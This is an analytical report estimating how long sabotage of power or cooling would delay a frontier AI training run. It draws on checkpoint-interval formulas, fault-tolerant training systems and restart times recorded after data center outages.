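# How far sabotage of power or cooling sets back a frontier AI training run

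## What a power or cooling attack interrupts, and how to measure the setback

A frontier AI training run is the computation, usually lasting months, that produces one of the most capable AI models of its time. It occupies tens of thousands of accelerators (chips built for AI computation, such as GPUs) at once, and these need steady power and cooling. Sabotage of either one stops the run. The available figures for how much time the developer then loses differ widely. At Meta, engineers can restart a run on roughly 100,000 accelerators within about ten minutes of a chip failure, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026). In *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study from the US firm Gladstone AI, Harris and Harris describe visiting a $2 billion data center and asking its security lead how long he would need to bring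 the facility back after a strike on one key component. He replied, "A year? Six months at least."

Six months is about 26,000 times ten minutes, but the two figures may both be right because they refer to different events. Meta's engineers deal with single parts that fail while the building still has power and cooling. In the failure log of a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 accelerators, cooling faults account for 0.3% of the interruptions, and loss of site power is not among the causes. The security lead was talking about a building, and was not asked about the model in training there, which its developer might be able to continue training somewhere else.

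*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the US policy institute IAPS, lists sabotage and theft among the aims of states that might target AI data centers. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones struck three Amazon cloud facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) calls this the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centers capable of AI work.

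### What a run needs from its site

A model is a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts in small steps. In each step, the accelerators process a batch of data, calculate how the numbers should change, exchange the results and apply them. A normal step at Meta's largest scale takes about 20 seconds. Training is usually synchronous, meaning that no accelerator begins the next step until all of them have finished the exchange, so one failure stops every accelerator in the run. The developer regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model and the training state from which the run can resume instead of starting over. An in-memory checkpoint is stored in the servers' own memory and reloads quickly, but is lost when the servers lose power. A persistent checkpoint is saved to storage that keeps its contents without power.

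Training a frontier model takes so much computation that developers need many accelerators at once. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing, estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ elementary calculations. Nvidia's H100, the accelerator commonly used as a yardstick, can do at most 1.979 × 10¹⁵ per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. At that speed, one H100 would need about 8,000 years, and 100,000 of them would need about a month. Real runs take longer because accelerators work well below their peak speed. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, trained for 90 to 100 days, according to Lee's *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (2025). Developers can increase computation by training for longer or using more accelerators, and Epoch AI attributes only about a third of the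 growth in training computation since 2018 to longer runs.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, illustrates the current scale of training runs. *Welcome to the AGI era* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI researcher Aidan Clark described it as the company's largest training run to that date. Its initial training used more than 100,000 GPUs at the Stargate data center in Texas, according to *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026).

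The largest sites have more capacity than any one run needs today. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the site Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle as the largest in operation as of November, able to supply about 1,037 megawatts to its computing hardware. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 follows with about 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, with about 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its data center estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. The estimates exclude the electricity used for cooling. With Epoch AI's usual allowance for Amazon's sites, New Carlisle as a whole would need about 1,240 megawatts at peak. Epoch AI also finds that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since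 August 2024.

The electricity passes through equipment that steps it down from grid voltage to the low voltage chips use, and nearly all of it becomes heat. If the power fails and no backup takes over, the servers stop at once and lose whatever was in memory. If the cooling fails, the accelerators overheat and slow down or shut themselves off, and in bad cases they break. American Security Project lists cascading shutdowns, equipment damage and destroyed hardware among the possible results. An attack on cooling can therefore set a run back by more than the length of the outage, even if the power stays on.

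Power is scarce enough to shape where training runs take place. SpaceXAI is building a 1.2-gigawatt power plant to bring its accelerators fully online, as Morales reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (2026). Limits on power and cooling are also pushing clusters of more than 100,000 accelerators beyond single data centers, according to Shilov in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (2026). Meta's cluster already spans several neighboring buildings. Its engineers divide the accelerators into replicas, groups of several thousand that each hold a full copy of the model and train on their own share of the data, and they keep each replica inside one building. If a building loses power, its replicas stop. Salpekar and colleagues designed their system so that the remaining replicas can continue when one stops. How far an attack sets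 back a run depends greatly on whether the run can continue with fewer accelerators or must wait until all of them are back.

### Four measures of the loss

People who write about sabotage often mean different things by "setback", and the differences are large enough to account for much of the disagreement.

Accelerator-hours lost is the broadest measure. One accelerator idle for one hour is one accelerator-hour, so a site with 500,000 accelerators that shuts down for a day loses 12 million. This is a good measure of cost but a poor measure of delay, because it covers everything on the site, including work for customers and small experiments. Epoch AI cautions that a data center does not necessarily serve a single training run.

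A run's delay is how much later it completes its last step. If a run used 100,000 of those 500,000 accelerators, a day without power would delay it by one day plus the time needed to redo any lost work, regardless of what happens to the other 400,000.

The delay to the finished model can be shorter or longer than that. Reinforcement learning and testing follow pretraining, the long first stage of training on a large amount of text and other data. OpenAI credits Astra's abilities to pretraining combined with reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training reinforces what succeeds. A developer that has lost a week may recover some of it by preparing the later stages during the outage, or by ending pretraining early and accepting a slightly weaker model. It may lose more than a week if other runs were waiting for the same accelerators.

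In a contest, the setback that matters is the change in the lead, meaning the time by which one developer or state is ahead of its nearest rival. If the leader finishes its model 30 days late and the rival keeps its pace, the lead shrinks by 30 days. It shrinks by less if the rival depends on copying or stealing the leader's work, since the rival then has to wait too.

Harris and Harris warn that an attack on an unprotected data center could set a US project back by "months or even years depending on supply chain delays". They are inferring the outcome of a race from the repair time of one facility. Such a setback is possible, but only if the run stays at that facility, the model cannot be finished any other way, and the rival keeps making progress. The quotation from the security lead is not evidence about any of these conditions.

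### The formula

The delay to the run is the easiest of the four to calculate from engineering facts, and the estimates for the model and the lead build on it. The unit is the full-cluster day, meaning the work that the whole undamaged cluster does in one day at its normal pace, routine failures included. With every term in days:

Setback in full-cluster days = outage + work since the last usable checkpoint + restart time + the sum of (share of cluster missing × days missing)

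The outage lasts from the moment training stops until both power and cooling are usable again, since training can't run on electricity without cooling. If only part of the site comes back and the run can resume on that part, the outage ends at that point, and the last term accounts for the part still offline.

After a halt, a training run must repeat the work it did since its last usable checkpoint. A power failure erases checkpoints held in memory, so the run has to restart from the newest one in persistent storage.

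Restart time begins when power and cooling are back and ends with the first new training step. Meta's ten minutes count as restart time, but Meta's engineers were restarting a cluster that was otherwise running.

The last term covers the period after training resumes on only part of the cluster. If 10% of the cluster is missing for 20 days, the run completes 18 full-cluster days of work and falls 2 days behind. When parts return on different dates, the term is the sum of each part's share of the cluster multiplied by the days it is missing during this period. Days after the run finishes don't count, even if accelerators are still missing.

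A full-cluster day of setback delays the run by one calendar day if the developer adds no capacity and training slows in proportion to the share of accelerators missing. That share has to include working accelerators that cannot take part. Suppose a cluster of 100,000 accelerators is divided into 20 replicas of 5,000, and one replica lacks a few servers for which there are no spares. If that replica cannot run without them, 5% of the cluster counts as missing, although nearly all of the replica's accelerators work. If the run cannot continue with fewer accelerators, the whole cluster counts as missing until the last replacement is in place.

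Moving work to other sites reduces the total setback. A second site that supplies half the cluster's capacity for 60 days takes 30 full-cluster days off it. Large developers have other sites. OpenAI had computing capacity equal to about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and Abilene then held the equivalent of about 250,000, or roughly 15%. But American Security Project finds that demand for AI computing outpaces supply, so moving an interrupted run usually displaces other work. The move saves the run time, but the company still loses as many accelerator-hours as it would have without it. The move also requires a persistent checkpoint that the developer can reach from outside the damaged site.

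### Four kinds of disruption

In a short halt, power or cooling fails and returns without breaking anything, so only the first three terms count. A six-hour outage, an hour of work to redo and an hour to restart would add up to eight hours, or a third of a full-cluster day. These figures, and those below, are only illustrative. In a 100-day run, such a loss would hardly affect the release date.

A halt with damaged chips begins the same way but leaves some accelerators out of use when the run resumes. Even if only 4% of the cluster is missing for 50 days, the last term comes to 2 full-cluster days, six times the loss from the blackout itself. The estimate then depends on how many accelerators failed and how quickly the developer can replace them, and hardly at all on how long the power was off.

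The security lead had in mind the loss of major facility equipment, and his six-month figure depends on how long a replacement takes to arrive and enter service. The accelerators may all be intact but have no power or cooling. The setback depends on how much of the cluster the lost equipment served. If it served a quarter of the cluster and was out for 180 days, the run would lose 45 full-cluster days, provided the rest could keep running. If it served the whole cluster and the developer simply waited, the run would lose 180 days, longer than the entire training of GPT-4. Hardly any developer would wait that long, so in this case the capacity it can find elsewhere affects the estimate more than any other figure.

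Repeated short halts can add up to a long delay, because each one brings its own outage, lost work and restart. If each halt took eight hours in all, one a week would stretch a 100-day run to about 105 days, and one a day would stretch it to 150. Ordinary chip failures have the same effect. Meta's engineers expected a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 accelerators. With a ten-minute recovery, that would leave 8 minutes of training in every 18, an effective training time (the share of elapsed time in which a run makes new progress) of 44%. The interval between halts matters as much as their length, because if power keeps failing before the run has saved a new persistent checkpoint, the run repeats the same work and makes no progress.

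## Work lost since the last checkpoint

How much work a run must repeat after an outage depends on how often the developer saves checkpoints and where it stores them. Developers usually make both choices with ordinary chip failures in mind, and those choices can work poorly when a whole site shuts down.

### What a checkpoint contains and why saving takes time

A checkpoint has to hold the model's parameters (the numbers that make it up) and the running averages that the training algorithm keeps for each one. Without those averages, the resumed run would not continue as the original would have. In the common setup that Han, Jiang and colleagues describe in *TierCheck* (2026), a checkpoint needs 14 bytes per parameter. Two bytes hold the parameter in the form most calculations use, and the other 12 hold a more precise copy and two running averages. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026)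 lists the smaller items, which are the step counter, the schedule that sets how large each adjustment is, and the state of the random number generators. To resume, the run also needs its place in the training data, which Meta's system records after every step.

A model with 2 trillion parameters, a size that Salpekar and colleagues mention, has a checkpoint of 28 terabytes at 14 bytes per parameter. Each accelerator holds only part of the state, so thousands of them write their parts at the same time. Meta's replicas hold identical copies of the model, so only one replica has to write the checkpoint.

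Saving a checkpoint usually has two stages, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues explain in *GoCkpt* (2025). First, the accelerators copy their state into their servers' ordinary memory, and training pauses so that the state doesn't change during the copy. Then a background process moves the copy to drives while training continues. The developer has a persistent checkpoint only after this second stage is complete.

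The background stage can slow training too, because it competes with training for the same connections. In *FFTrainer*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured training steps seven times as long as normal while a background save was running. Storage can become congested when many servers write at once. On a cluster of 504 accelerators, Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) found that the average write request took 2.0 seconds, including 1.9 seconds in a queue. Writes reached only 16% of the storage system's maximum speed.

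### The Young/Daly interval

Frequent saves take time from training, and infrequent ones leave more work to repeat after a failure. A short calculation gives the best compromise. Let δ be the time each save takes from training, T the time between saves and M the mean time between failures. Saving then uses a share δ/T of the run's time. A failure comes, on average, halfway between two saves, so it costs T/2 of repeated work, and there is one failure in every period M. The total share of time lost is

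Cost = δ/T + T/(2M)

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The cost is lowest where its derivative with respect to T, −δ/T² + 1/(2M), equals zero, which gives

T = √(2δM)

At this interval the two terms are equal and add up to √(2δ/M). Young published the formula for the interval in 1974 and Daly refined it in 2006 to include restart time, so engineers call it the Young/Daly interval.

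Suppose a save takes 30 seconds and failures come every 18 minutes, as Meta's engineers expect at 100,000 accelerators. The best interval between saves is then T = √(2 × 30 × 1,080) ≈ 255 seconds, or about 4 minutes. Even at this interval, saving and repeating work would take about 24% of the run's time, before counting restarts.

That example is near the limit of where the formula works. According to *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013), the formula is a good first approximation for many patterns of failure, but only if saving and restarting are both much quicker than the time between failures. A ten-minute restart is not much shorter than the 18 minutes between failures. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) derives a version for such cases that includes the restart time R and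 maximizes the share of time the system is available: T = δ + √(δ² + 2δ(M + R)). With R at ten minutes, the best interval rises from about 4 minutes to nearly 6.

Lablup's cluster was far smaller and failed far less often. It trained a 102-billion-parameter model in 2025. Lablup analyzed 55 days of the cluster's records, including 523 checkpoints of about 1.3 terabytes each, and estimated save times of 18 to 31.7 seconds, depending on the phase of training. It counted 23 abnormal stops in 1,294 hours of training, so M was 56.2 hours.

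For most of that period, the run saved every 2.2 hours, about three times the optimal interval of 45 minutes. Saving and repeating work took 2.20% of the time, compared with a minimum of about 1.33% under the formula. In the last phase, the run saved every 81.5 minutes instead of the optimal 58, and the share of time lost was 1.82% instead of 1.72%. A developer can therefore be far from the best interval and lose less than an additional 1% of the run's time.

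The average loss per stop in Lablup's records was 0.98 hours, close to half of the usual interval between checkpoints. Operators timed some stops to fall within minutes of a save, while some unexpected failures erased two to three hours of work.

### Why a site-wide outage is different

The Young/Daly interval is designed for long runs with many random, independent failures. A site-wide outage may happen once or never, so it has no meaningful average frequency. It also destroys copies of the training state that ordinary failures leave intact.

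Because other servers keep running when one fails, many systems store a copy of each server's state in another server's memory, which the run can read much faster than storage. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHOENIX*, calculate how safe this is. They divide the state into 128 parts, store each part on two servers and give each server a one-in-a-million chance of failing in any step. Over 100,000 steps, the chance of losing both copies of at least one part is about 1 in 80,000.

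But Xie and colleagues point out that this calculation doesn't hold when servers share a switch or a power unit, because those servers can fail together. They propose keeping each copy in a separate group of servers, with no such equipment shared between groups. If each group has a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing in a step, two copies still leave a risk of about 13% over the run, and three copies bring it back to about 1 in 80,000. These figures are valid only if the groups fail independently, because they come from multiplying the groups' failure probabilities. If the whole site loses power, all the copies in memory disappear at once, however many there are.

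Han and colleagues describe the same effect within a single rack. A power or cooling failure there can wipe the memory of every server in the rack, leaving only the checkpoint in remote storage. They put each server's backup in the same rack anyway, because the connection is faster and such failures are rare. "Remote" in this literature means storage that servers reach over a network, which may be in the same building.

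The age of the last persistent checkpoint determines how much work a site-wide power loss erases. If the outage comes at a moment unrelated to the saving schedule, the average loss is half the interval between persistent saves. *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) finds that this average does not depend on the statistical pattern of the failures. The worst loss is the whole interval, which happens when power fails just before a new save. If the background stage takes another ten minutes to finish, both figures rise by ten minutes, because the run cannot use an incomplete checkpoint.

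A short warning can prevent most of the loss. If backup power briefly keeps the servers, network and storage running, or if a cooling failure leaves the servers on, the run may be able to save one last checkpoint. Saving a checkpoint the size of Lablup's takes about half a minute. A 28-terabyte checkpoint would take almost 12 minutes at Lablup's measured average of 40 gigabytes per second, so a large run would need faster storage to finish saving in time.

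### How better protection can lengthen the interval

Meta's run at 100,000 accelerators writes a persistent checkpoint every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. This interval is eight times the 4-minute interval calculated above and longer than the expected time between failures. If the run reloaded that checkpoint after every failure, it would repeat about 16.7 minutes of work each time, as Xie and colleagues calculate, and would make almost no progress. Meta avoids this by having a recovering replica copy the current state from a healthy one. Salpekar and colleagues reserve the persistent checkpoint for restarting the full system.

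For persistent checkpoints, M should therefore count only the failures that require them. Kim, Kim and Kim apply this rule in *Leto* (2026), a system for recovering without a checkpoint when the hardware still works. If a share h of failures needs no checkpoint, M in the formula becomes M/(1 − h). If h is 90%, M becomes ten times as long and the best interval between checkpoints about three times as long.

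This saves time in normal operation but increases the loss in a blackout. Consider a developer that can recover from every ordinary failure using checkpoints in memory, and needs persistent checkpoints only for a site-wide outage, which it expects once a year. If each save takes 30 seconds, the formula gives an interval of about 12 hours between saves, so an outage destroys 6 hours of work on average. The developer would have little reason to save more often just to guard against outages, because hourly saves would take about 20 hours from a 100-day run, which is more than they could preserve in one outage.

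*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives 30 minutes or 100 steps as examples of the intervals at which developers save checkpoints to remote storage. An analyst cannot assume that a developer with better recovery software would lose less work in a blackout.

### Which newer methods help after a blackout

Several recent systems save at every training step, so a failure erases at most seconds of work. At ByteDance, Wan and colleagues do this with less than 0.9% overhead by spreading the backups among machines in the cluster, which also avoids a slow fetch from remote storage. Zhao and colleagues send copies to neighboring servers whenever the training network is idle. On 128 accelerators, their system cut recovery time from about 1,000 seconds to 29. Xie and colleagues replaced failed servers with spares in under 40 seconds on up to 512 accelerators.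 Copies in memory make these recoveries fast, but they are lost if the whole cluster loses power.

A copy on a drive inside each server survives if the drives are undamaged. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends saving to these drives first and then copying to shared storage in the background. After a blackout, the run could resume from the local drives, but it needs every server's part of the checkpoint. If some servers do not come back and their parts exist nowhere else, the run must use the older checkpoint in shared storage.

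Checkmate, a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, saves checkpoints without using the accelerators (Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *CHECKMATE*). In every training step, accelerators already exchange gradients, the numbers that determine how each parameter should change. Checkmate programs the network switches to send an extra copy of the gradients to a small group of ordinary servers, which apply the same changes to their own copy of the model. This gives a new checkpoint after every step without slowing training. Compared with existing systems, Checkmate reduced the work repeated after a failure by 80% to 97.1%. A cluster of about 16,000 accelerators would need 256 extra switch ports, less than 0.8% more network equipment.

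The test cluster had only 12 training servers and 4 ordinary ones. Every system compared wrote to a dummy drive that discards its data, so the results measure recovery from memory, not from persistent storage. The ordinary servers connect to the same switches as the training servers, so a site-wide outage would erase their copies unless they had their own backup power. The design could still help indirectly, because ordinary servers could write checkpoints to storage continuously without interrupting the accelerators. Storage speed would then determine the interval between checkpoints. Bhardwaj and colleagues did not test this.

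Leto depends even more on hardware that stays powered. It keeps the model's state in accelerator memory, outside the training program, and recovery data in server memory. If the program crashes but the hardware still works, a standby program takes over within 6 to 19 seconds and repeats at most the interrupted step. Such crashes are common. Kim and colleagues cite ByteDance records in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures. After a power loss, nothing remains in memory to recover, so Leto uses its ordinary checkpoints.

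The improvements that still help after a blackout are those that make saves to persistent storage faster or less disruptive to training. Zhang and colleagues spread the copying from accelerators over several training steps, correct the copied parts for changes made between those steps, and write the result to drives. Their method shortened training interruptions by up to 86.7% compared with the best earlier transfer method. A similar reduction would shorten a 30-second interruption to about 4 seconds, so hourly saves would take 0.11% of the run's time instead of 0.83%. Han and colleagues combine fast copies in memory with less frequent full checkpoints in remote storage. In tests on 16 accelerators, their system recovered from the simulated loss of a rack 1.3 to 2.5 times as fast as earlier systems, although the run could resume only from the last full checkpoint in remote storage.

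### When the storage is damaged as well

If storage only loses power, no extra work is lost, because the checkpoints are still there when power returns. If the outage or a related fire or flood destroys the drives, the run has to restart from the newest copy stored elsewhere. Keeping the last three checkpoints, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests, protects against a faulty save, but not against damage to a building that holds all three.

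If the checkpoints are lost and no copy exists elsewhere, the developer has to restart the run from the beginning. A run that had completed 60 days of training would lose 60 full-cluster days, even if every accelerator survived. Lost work is a small part of the setback in most outages, but in this case it could be nearly all of it.

Preventing this takes little bandwidth. Sending a 28-terabyte checkpoint off the site every hour requires a steady 62 gigabits per second. Each server in Lablup's cluster has eight 400-gigabit-per-second network ports for training traffic, so the hourly copy would use less than a sixth of one port's capacity. A long-distance connection costs more than a cable within a building, but 62 gigabits per second is small for a site with 100,000 accelerators. One copy a day would need only 2.6 gigabits per second. Copying every 20-second step would need about 11,000 gigabits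 per second, which explains why methods that save every step keep their copies close to the accelerators.

Transfer time adds to the age of the copy. At 62 gigabits per second, each hourly checkpoint takes the full hour to arrive, so the newest complete copy elsewhere is between one and two hours old. A 400-gigabit connection would deliver each checkpoint in a little over nine minutes and reduce the copy's average age from 90 minutes to about 39. Storage needs are also modest. Three checkpoints of this size take 84 terabytes, while Lablup's storage use grew by about 510 terabytes in 55 days, mainly from accumulated checkpoints.

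An off-site copy of a checkpoint protects the work done up to that point. Continuing the run at the second site also requires the training data and software there. The copy does not shorten the outage at the original site, and the developer has to guard a second site against theft.

### The loss for 100,000 accelerators

If a run on 100,000 accelerators saves a checkpoint to persistent storage every hour and the storage survives, a site-wide power loss erases half an hour of work on average, or 100,000 × 0.5 = 50,000 accelerator-hours. The most it can erase is an hour of work, or 100,000 accelerator-hours. At the cloud prices given by Bhardwaj and colleagues, about $9 per accelerator-hour, the average loss is worth roughly $450,000. It delays the run by about 0.02 full-cluster days.

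The same calculation for other intervals gives the following averages. The worst case is double in each row.

| Time between usable persistent checkpoints | Average work lost | Accelerator-hours | Full-cluster days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 minutes (Meta's interval) | 17 minutes | 28,000 | 0.01 |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 50,000 | 0.02 |
| 2.2 hours (Lablup's usual interval) | 67 minutes | 111,000 | 0.05 |
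| 12 hours | 6 hours | 600,000 | 0.25 |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 1.2 million | 0.5 |

The last row could describe a developer that saves hourly on site but sends only one copy a day elsewhere, and then loses its on-site storage. Transfer time would add to the setback.

If outages keep recurring, the developer can save more often. If each save takes 30 seconds and there is one outage a day at an unpredictable time, the Young/Daly interval is about 38 minutes. Each outage would then erase 19 minutes of work on average, and saving would take about 1.3% of training time.

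## Restarting a run after a whole site goes down

When power and cooling return after a site-wide outage, the developer has to turn tens of thousands of servers back on before it can resume training from a checkpoint. Meta's ten-minute figure covers only the last part of this work. Computing centers have often needed several hours, and sometimes more than a day, to restart from a full shutdown.

### The steps of a restart

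Salpekar and colleagues timed a restart in four steps. The first is replacing any failed servers. This takes up to five minutes if Meta stops the whole job, returns its accelerators to the company's internal cloud and requests a new set. Keeping a few warm standbys (spare servers that are powered on and ready to take over) removes most of that wait.

The accelerators then have to rebuild their connections to one another before they can exchange results. With communication software that Meta had modified to start faster, this took 17 seconds on 16,000 accelerators and about 200 seconds on 98,000. Zhao and colleagues cite another setup that took 1,000 seconds to reconnect only 2,048 accelerators.

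Next, the servers start the training program, run a health check and load the checkpoint. At Meta, these steps took hardly any longer on larger clusters. Common training software can't start loading the checkpoint until the connections are ready, and part of Zhao and colleagues' improvement came from loading the checkpoint while the connections were being set up.

Finally, the first training step took several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds, because the program has to line up the coming batches of data and compile code for the accelerators. The time varied most when Meta stopped the whole job and restarted it, as a developer would have to do after a blackout.

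Meta's engineers could not repeat these measurements at full scale, so the individual timings are noisy. They doubt that any amount of tuning will keep restart time constant as clusters grow. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2026) project in *SPARe* that a cluster of 600,000 accelerators might need more than an hour for each restart. They expect ordinary failures every five minutes at that size, so training would hardly advance. A blackout would require only one such restart, which would delay the run by about an hour.

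### Letting the healthy replicas continue

Ordinary failures would limit a synchronous run on 100,000 accelerators to an effective training time of 44%. Meta's answer is to restart only the replica that contains the failed part. Each replica does a separate share of the work, so losing one of 12 cuts the run's speed by a twelfth.

When a replica is lost, the others pause, drop it from their exchange of results and continue training. Once its servers are working again, the lost replica copies the current model from a healthy one while the others train the next step. At the end of that step, it contributes a zero to the exchange and applies the same changes as the others, so its model then matches theirs.

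Salpekar and colleagues assume that repairing the replica still takes ten of the 18 minutes between failures, but that the whole run stops for only three of them. For the other seven, 11 of the 12 replicas are training. Effective training time is then

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 ≈ 80%

The formula in their paper has 11/18 in place of 11/12, evidently a misprint, since it would give 68%.

This result comes from a single short test in which engineers stopped one of 12 replicas, each with 8,192 H100s. Together the replicas used about 98,000 H100s in four buildings to train a model with several trillion parameters. Training halted for about three minutes when the replica went down and for another 100 seconds when it rejoined, for a total of about 4 minutes and 40 seconds. The engineers traced 90 seconds of this to a software bug and a mechanism that prevents abrupt changes in power use. They found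 a remedy for each but had not yet repeated the test, so the three-minute total assumes that the remedies work. With the stalls they measured, effective training time would be about 72%.

The benefit of continuing with the healthy replicas also depends on how often parts fail. Meta's job on 32,000 accelerators had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. With eight accelerators in a server, a job on 100,000 accelerators would be interrupted about every 50 minutes at that rate. Synchronous training would then reach 80%, and continuing with the healthy replicas would raise this to about 93%.

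### What a cold site adds

Ten minutes is a lower bound for restarting a whole facility, because nearly all of Meta's servers were running during the test and the network and storage were working. After a site-wide power loss, the warm standbys are off too, and much has to be done before the first of Meta's four steps can begin.

In HPE's *System Power On Procedures*, a manual for Cray supercomputers, operators start the management servers first, then the liquid-cooled cabinets and their cooling units. They make sure the file systems are available before booting the computing servers, and run health checks before letting anyone use the machine.

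Power usually comes back in stages. Operators also have reason to add the accelerators' load gradually. Malik (2026) reports in *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* that rapid swings in demand at AI data centers already make batteries, generators and cooling systems malfunction or wear out early.

Cooling has to work before the servers can run for long. After a backup-power failure in 2025 stopped the chillers and water pumps at Brookhaven National Laboratory (2025), staff restarted the cooling equipment first and the computers only when both power and cooling were back. Sometimes the cooling also depends on heat from the computers. Argonne National Laboratory's *Outage update* (2016) explains that the chillers there could run only if the room was warm enough, so staff had to coordinate restarting the cooling and the computers. They decided not to try that night because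 they had no estimate of when power would return.

Before restarting, operators may also want proof that the cooling will last. In September 2024, Georgia Tech's data center regained cooling at 8:43 p.m., but its operator monitored the system overnight and didn't give the all-clear until 6:00 a.m., according to IsDown's *Outage in Georgia Tech IT* (2024), an archive of the university's status notices. Staff then tested the clusters and released them one at a time. When cooling failed at a New Zealand research computing center in July 2026, staff ruled out restarting before the next morning and said a restart would depend on stable temperatures and a check of cooling capacity, according to NeSI's *HPC and RDC down* (2026). An analyst can count such a wait as either outage or restart time, as long as the formula includes it only once.

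Storage problems can delay a restart even when the servers work. At the University of California, Davis, power was back by 8:12 p.m. on July 5, 2026, but staff could not start the file system, and data center operators were unavailable until morning. UC Davis' *Hive is down due to another partial power failure* (2026) reports that the file system was running again at 9:01 a.m. In February 2026, a power event at the cloud provider Lambda rebooted every accelerator server in one data center at once. The servers came back quickly, but their storage had disconnected and customers' jobs failed, according to Pingoru's *Lambda GPU Cloud incident* (2026).

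If operators suspect that stored data is corrupt, checking it can take days. The US supercomputing center NERSC scheduled a full scan of one file system alongside a planned power shutdown in 2025. Hartman-Baker estimated in *NERSC Sitewide Power Outage, January 27-February 1, 2025* that combining the two would save at least three days of downtime. A developer would probably not scan everything before restarting a run, because it needs only one good checkpoint and the training data, and could verify those first.

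The health checks matter more for a large synchronous run than for most computing, because one bad server can stop the whole run. A university cluster, by contrast, can reopen with some servers missing. If 30 faulty servers passed the checks and then failed one after another, each forcing a ten-minute restart, the run would lose five hours. A Meta tool finds the server responsible for a stalled job within seconds, and it identified the right one in 97.8% of about 1,500 deliberately caused failures. Those tests used jobs with hundreds of accelerators. Servers that give wrong results without reporting an error take longer to find.

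### How long cold restarts have taken

One of the clearest measurements comes from the Cori supercomputer in California, which its operators shut down twice in October 2019 because the utility was cutting power to prevent wildfires. Both times, bringing everything back took six to eight hours after the power returned, according to DCD's *How California's wildfires took down supercomputer*. Conditions were favorable, since the staff had about five hours' warning before the first shutdown and took two to three hours to stop the machine in an orderly way, and generators kept the network and some of the storage running. The laboratory's computing director said lessons from the first shutdown helped with the second, but the second restart took about as long.

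Systems hit by the same outage can also take different amounts of time to restart. At 2:18 a.m. on April 19, 2026, a data center in Holyoke, Massachusetts, which several universities share, lost cooling and shut down completely. Boston University's *Shared Computing Cluster (SCC) Offline* (2026) explains that a dip in the utility's voltage had tripped circuit breakers. The university had its own cluster back by 6:00. Harvard's staff reported that power was fully restored at 7:39 and that most of their systems were working by about 9:00, according to IsDown's *MGHPCC Power Loss* (2026). The login and account services of a research cloud in the same building were unreachable until its staff fixed them on April 21. Pingoru's *MGHPCC Power Loss is causing our system-wide unavailability of NERC services* (2026) shows that two of the cloud's computing clusters were usable in the meantime.

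Georgia Tech had another cooling failure in May 2026 and shut down its computing servers before they could overheat. Storage stayed on in a separately cooled room. IsDown's *PACE emergency shutdown due to cooling failure* (2026) reports that the first cluster was running again about an hour and a half after cooling came back, while staff were still preparing two others.

| Site and date | What had returned | Time until computing resumed |
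|---|---|---|
| Harvard, April 2026 | Power | About 1.5 hours for most systems |
| Georgia Tech, May 2026 | Cooling | About 1.5 hours for the first of three clusters |
| Cori, October 2019 | Power | 6 to 8 hours, on two occasions |
| Georgia Tech, September 2024 | Cooling | Over 9 hours before staff could begin powering up |
| UC Davis, July 2026 | Power | About 13 hours until the file system worked |

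These cases suggest a restart time of 1.5 to 13 hours, or 0.06 to 0.5 full-cluster days, for a site with no lasting damage. Meta's ten minutes would add less than 0.01 full-cluster days.

Frontier sites are much larger than any of these. Cori drew 3.9 megawatts, while Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) estimates that the computing hardware at OpenAI's Abilene site can draw 824 megawatts and has the capacity of about 1.02 million H100s. Restart time would not grow in proportion to size, because servers boot in parallel and a large company can assign more people to the work. But at a bigger site, more servers fail to restart and more equipment has to be started in the right order. The lower end of the range is probably too optimistic for a run that needs 100,000 accelerators at once.

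### Finding the cause before restarting

All of these outages had ordinary causes, and the operators could usually restart as soon as the equipment worked. After sabotage, operators would also want to find out what had happened and be sure it would not happen again, because a second outage during the restart could damage equipment or erase the recovered work.

Even an accident can call for this kind of caution. In another power failure at Holyoke, when both the grid supply and a generator failed, operators found the cause of the generator fault before they began restoring power to the building. Harvard's staff waited for stable power, confirmed that the network was working and then started their systems in stages. Harvard FAS Research Computing's *Major power event at MGHPCC (Holyoke) data center* gives the total time as 40 hours and 58 minutes, even though the cluster's hardware had only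 minor problems.

If the developer suspects that someone has tampered with software, it may have to reinstall the software on every server. Georgia Tech's response to a serious Linux vulnerability in April 2026 gives a rough idea of how long this takes. Staff shut down every server in three clusters for work that lasted about 23 hours (IsDown, *Remediation work for Linux vulnerability*, 2026). They were rebuilding and fixing nearly 2,000 computing servers (Pingoru, *Georgia Tech IT incident*, 2026), while a run on 100,000 accelerators uses about 12,500. More automation could make up for the difference in size, but Georgia Tech's staff already knew what the flaw was and did not have to investigate a break-in first.

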